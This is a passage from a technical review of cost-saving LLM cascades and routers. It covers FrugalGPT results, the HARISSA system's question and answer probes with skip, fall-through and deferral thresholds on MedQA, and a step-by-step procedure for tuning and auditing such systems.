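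For classifying gold-price headlines, the optimiser selected a cascade that runs GPT-J with a cutoff of 0.96, then J1-L with a cutoff of 0.37, then GPT-4. Only 16.6% of headlines reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 points more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on 6% of the headlines.

Over five datasets, the cascade matched the best single model at a lower cost, with savings ranging from 52% on free-form science questions to 98% on the headlines. On the headlines, a much simpler cascade of only GPT-J and GPT-4 matched GPT-4 at 60% lower cost. It accepted GPT-J's answer if the average token probability was high enough.

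The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so these savings apply to familiar questions. The results held up when the researchers varied the proportions of the four headline categories, but this is a milder change than a new subject. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists the savings from FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM side by side and warns that they aren't directly comparable, because each depends on its own models, questions and operating point.

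*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router can't revise its choice after seeing an answer, and that an ordinary cascade can't choose freely which model comes next. Its method can stop or call any unused model at each step. Seeing an answer can improve routing slightly. In a test on questions that require several facts, *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that routing with scores computed after generation reached an F1 score (a measure of answer overlap) of 0.314, compared with 0.300 for the best question-only router.

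### Two probes and three thresholds

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a question flag and an answer flag in one system. The system is designed for organisations, such as clinics, that have to keep data on their own hardware and so can't send hard questions to a commercial model. Instead, it can use more of its own computation on a question or pass it to a person.

The experiments cover two settings. On a single device, Qwen 3.5 4B either answers directly or reasons first. On a server, the choices are four sizes of the same model family (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B), all without extended reasoning. For training, every option answers every question, and the answers are graded. The model is fine-tuned so that its hidden states predict those grades, then linear probes are fitted and calibrated on separate questions. For option k, the question probe gives uₖ, the chance that the option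 will answer correctly, and the answer probe gives cₖ, the chance that the answer it wrote is correct.

The system has a skip threshold τ, a fall-through threshold τ_f and a deferral threshold τ_d. It works through the options from cheapest to most expensive:

1. For any option except the last, skip it without generating if uₖ < τ.
2. Otherwise, generate its answer. Stop with that answer if cₖ ≥ τ_f, or discard it and move to the next option.
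3. If no earlier answer was good enough, generate the last option's answer and stop with it.
4. Deliver the chosen answer if its score is at least τ_d. Otherwise, defer the question to a person.

The objective for setting the thresholds is to minimise

P(wrong answer delivered) + λ × (average seconds per question) + μ × P(deferred).

Here λ is the number of wrong answers considered as bad as one second of time, and μ is the number considered as bad as one deferral. The researchers treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10 seconds on the device and 0.5 seconds on the server, so λ is 0.001 on the device and 0.02 on the server. Like Fanconi and van der Schaar's similar formula, this one does not account for the person's mistakes.

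On the device, the answer probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA's medical exam questions, and the question probe had 0.63. A classifier trained only on the question's text reached about 0.54. The study doesn't report how well the answer probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question. But question difficulty that the question probe or the text classifier could detect would explain only a small part of the answer probe's lead.

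The table shows results on MedQA with deferral turned off.

| Setting and policy | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Device, always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Device, always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 |
| Device, HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 |
| Device, HARISSA without the answer check | 85.2% | 55.1 |
| Server, 4B model only | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Server, 27B model only | 88.4% | 29.9 |
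| Server, FrugalGPT | 69.4% | 11.4 |
| Server, HARISSA | 81.8% | 11.6 |
| Server, HARISSA without the question check | 75.5% | 13.3 |
| Server, HARISSA without the answer check | 77.3% | 10.1 |

On the device, the system reasoned on 29% of the questions, and its accuracy was within half a point of that of reasoning on all of them. Over the three test sets, it was 0.8 points less accurate than always reasoning. The researchers report that it was 2.7 times faster, but this is the average of three ratios, and the average time per question fell by a factor of 2.3.

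### When the question check is worth running

On the device, tuning set the skip threshold to 0, which turns the question check off. On the server, removing the check lowered the score by 6.3 points. The time each option takes explains most of this difference. Suppose the faster option takes time s, the next option takes time ℓ, and the system keeps the faster option's answer with probability a. Trying the faster option first takes s + (1 − a)ℓ on average, while skipping it takes ℓ. Ignoring differences in accuracy, skipping therefore saves time only when a is below s/ℓ.

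On the device, s/ℓ is 9.8/81, or 12%. The direct answer is right 79% of the time, so few questions have less than a 12% chance of a right direct answer, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.63 can't reliably pick them out. Even a perfect router that sent the same 29% of questions to reasoning would save only 2.8 seconds per question. On the server, the 2B model takes 5.8 seconds and the 4B model takes 9.8, so s/ℓ is 59%. The 2B model is right on only 46% of the questions, so skipping it is usually better. The tuned skip threshold was about 0.6.

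Much of the server result therefore comes from avoiding one poor model. FrugalGPT had to run the 2B model on every question, and it was slower and less accurate than the 4B model alone. HARISSA beat FrugalGPT by 12 points, but it beat the 4B model by only 3 and took 1.8 seconds longer. On a set of general reasoning questions, the 2B model was less accurate than the 4B model, and also slower because it wrote longer answers. On medical entrance questions, the 4B model alone reached 63.1% and HARISSA 60.2%, though HARISSA was slightly faster. Removing a weak model from the cascade is worth trying before training a probe to skip it.

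Without the answer check, the system becomes a router, and its accuracy on MedQA falls from 81.8% to 77.3%. It returns wrong answers from the 4B model that the full system would have passed to the 9B model. This router is slightly worse than using the 4B model for everything.

Alkiek and colleagues also tried generating an answer with all four model sizes and delivering the one with the highest answer score. This reached 89.7%, only 1.3 points above the 27B model alone, and took more than twice as long. Always choosing the best of the four answers would have reached 95.3%. They trained and calibrated each probe for one size, and the answer with the higher score was not reliably the better one when the scores came from different sizes.

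The best settings also depend on the model family. With Cogito, another small model, reasoning raised accuracy on MedQA so much that the system used it on every question.

### Where simpler scores did better

The answer probe can also choose which answers to hand to a person. It was compared with three other scores: the likelihood of the answer, the gap between the two most probable options, and the confidence of a model trained to rate its own answers. With 10% of questions deferred, the probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of the six combinations of setting and dataset. In the on-device setting, it left wrong answers on 4.9% of general reasoning questions, compared with 7.6% for likelihood.

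The exception was the medical entrance questions on the server, where likelihood and the gap between options each left about one percentage point fewer wrong answers than the probe. Both scores come from the model's output probabilities and need no training, so a developer should compare any probe with them on the questions it is meant for.

At the tuned thresholds, the system deferred 8.7% of MedQA questions on the device and reduced wrong answers from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions. On the server, it deferred nothing on either medical dataset and gave wrong answers to 18.2% and 39.8% of questions. It deferred nothing there because τ_d was set equal to τ_f. Any answer that stops the cascade early has already passed τ_f, so only answers from the last option can fail the deferral check, and no question in these two datasets reached the 27B model. A separate, stricter τ_d would have let the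 system defer doubtful answers from the smaller models.

All three test sets were multiple choice, and the researchers calculated times from measurements on a data-centre processor, not a laptop or phone. With a skip threshold of 0, the full system and the version without the question check should be identical, but the paper lists 85.7% for one and 86.6% for the other on MedQA, an unexplained difference.

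### A procedure for using both flags

1. Check answerability first. A larger model can't find an answer that doesn't exist, so a question with a false premise needs a correction or a request for clarification. Give this check its own error limit, as Wagner did. Its mistakes are common on real questions, so a flagged question should get a closer look and not an automatic refusal.

2. Use a question flag where generation is expensive. Estimate how often the system would keep the cheap model's answer and compare that share with s/ℓ. To choose between models, collect graded answers from each of them on the same questions, so that the flag can predict the difference in success. Compare the result with the best single model at a similar cost, and with a cascade that leaves out the weakest model.

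3. Check the answer before delivery, whichever model wrote it. Start with likelihood, which costs nothing extra, and use a probe or a judge if it does better on the questions that reach this stage. Keep the cutoff for trying another model separate from the cutoff for deferring to a person, because the two decisions have different costs.

4. Tune the thresholds together. Have every model answer every tuning question once, then save the grades, scores and costs. Software can replay any combination of thresholds on these records without generating anything new, so three thresholds with ten values each give 1,000 combinations to compare cheaply. Include the reviewer's errors and fee in the total cost. Then remove each check in turn and retune, to see whether it is worth keeping, and measure the final error rate on fresh answers.

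5. Audit answers that no check flagged. Suppose the error rate among delivered answers should be 5%, and staff grade 200 of them at random each month. They should find about 10 errors. An alarm at 17 or more would go off by chance about one month in 40, and would catch a doubling of the error rate to 10% about four months in five. The system also needs to run the cheap model on a small random share of the questions it would normally skip. Otherwise, nobody finds out if the question flag has become too strict.

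6. Track the share of questions that the system skips, moves up, withholds and defers. These shares need no grading, so a sudden change can reveal a problem before the next audit does.

7. Refit after any change of model, prompt or user mix. A new model needs new probes, because its hidden states differ. Improving a cheap model also changes which questions it can handle, and *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a system, RouteNLP, that retrains its router each time for this reason. A new prompt can shift the scores, so recheck the cutoffs even if the model is the same. For new users, collect graded answers to their questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort had an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH when trained on similar problems, but only 0.54 when trained on grade-school ones. The amount of new data needed may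 be modest, since 1,500 graded questions were enough to make Ong and colleagues' routers useful on an unfamiliar exam.
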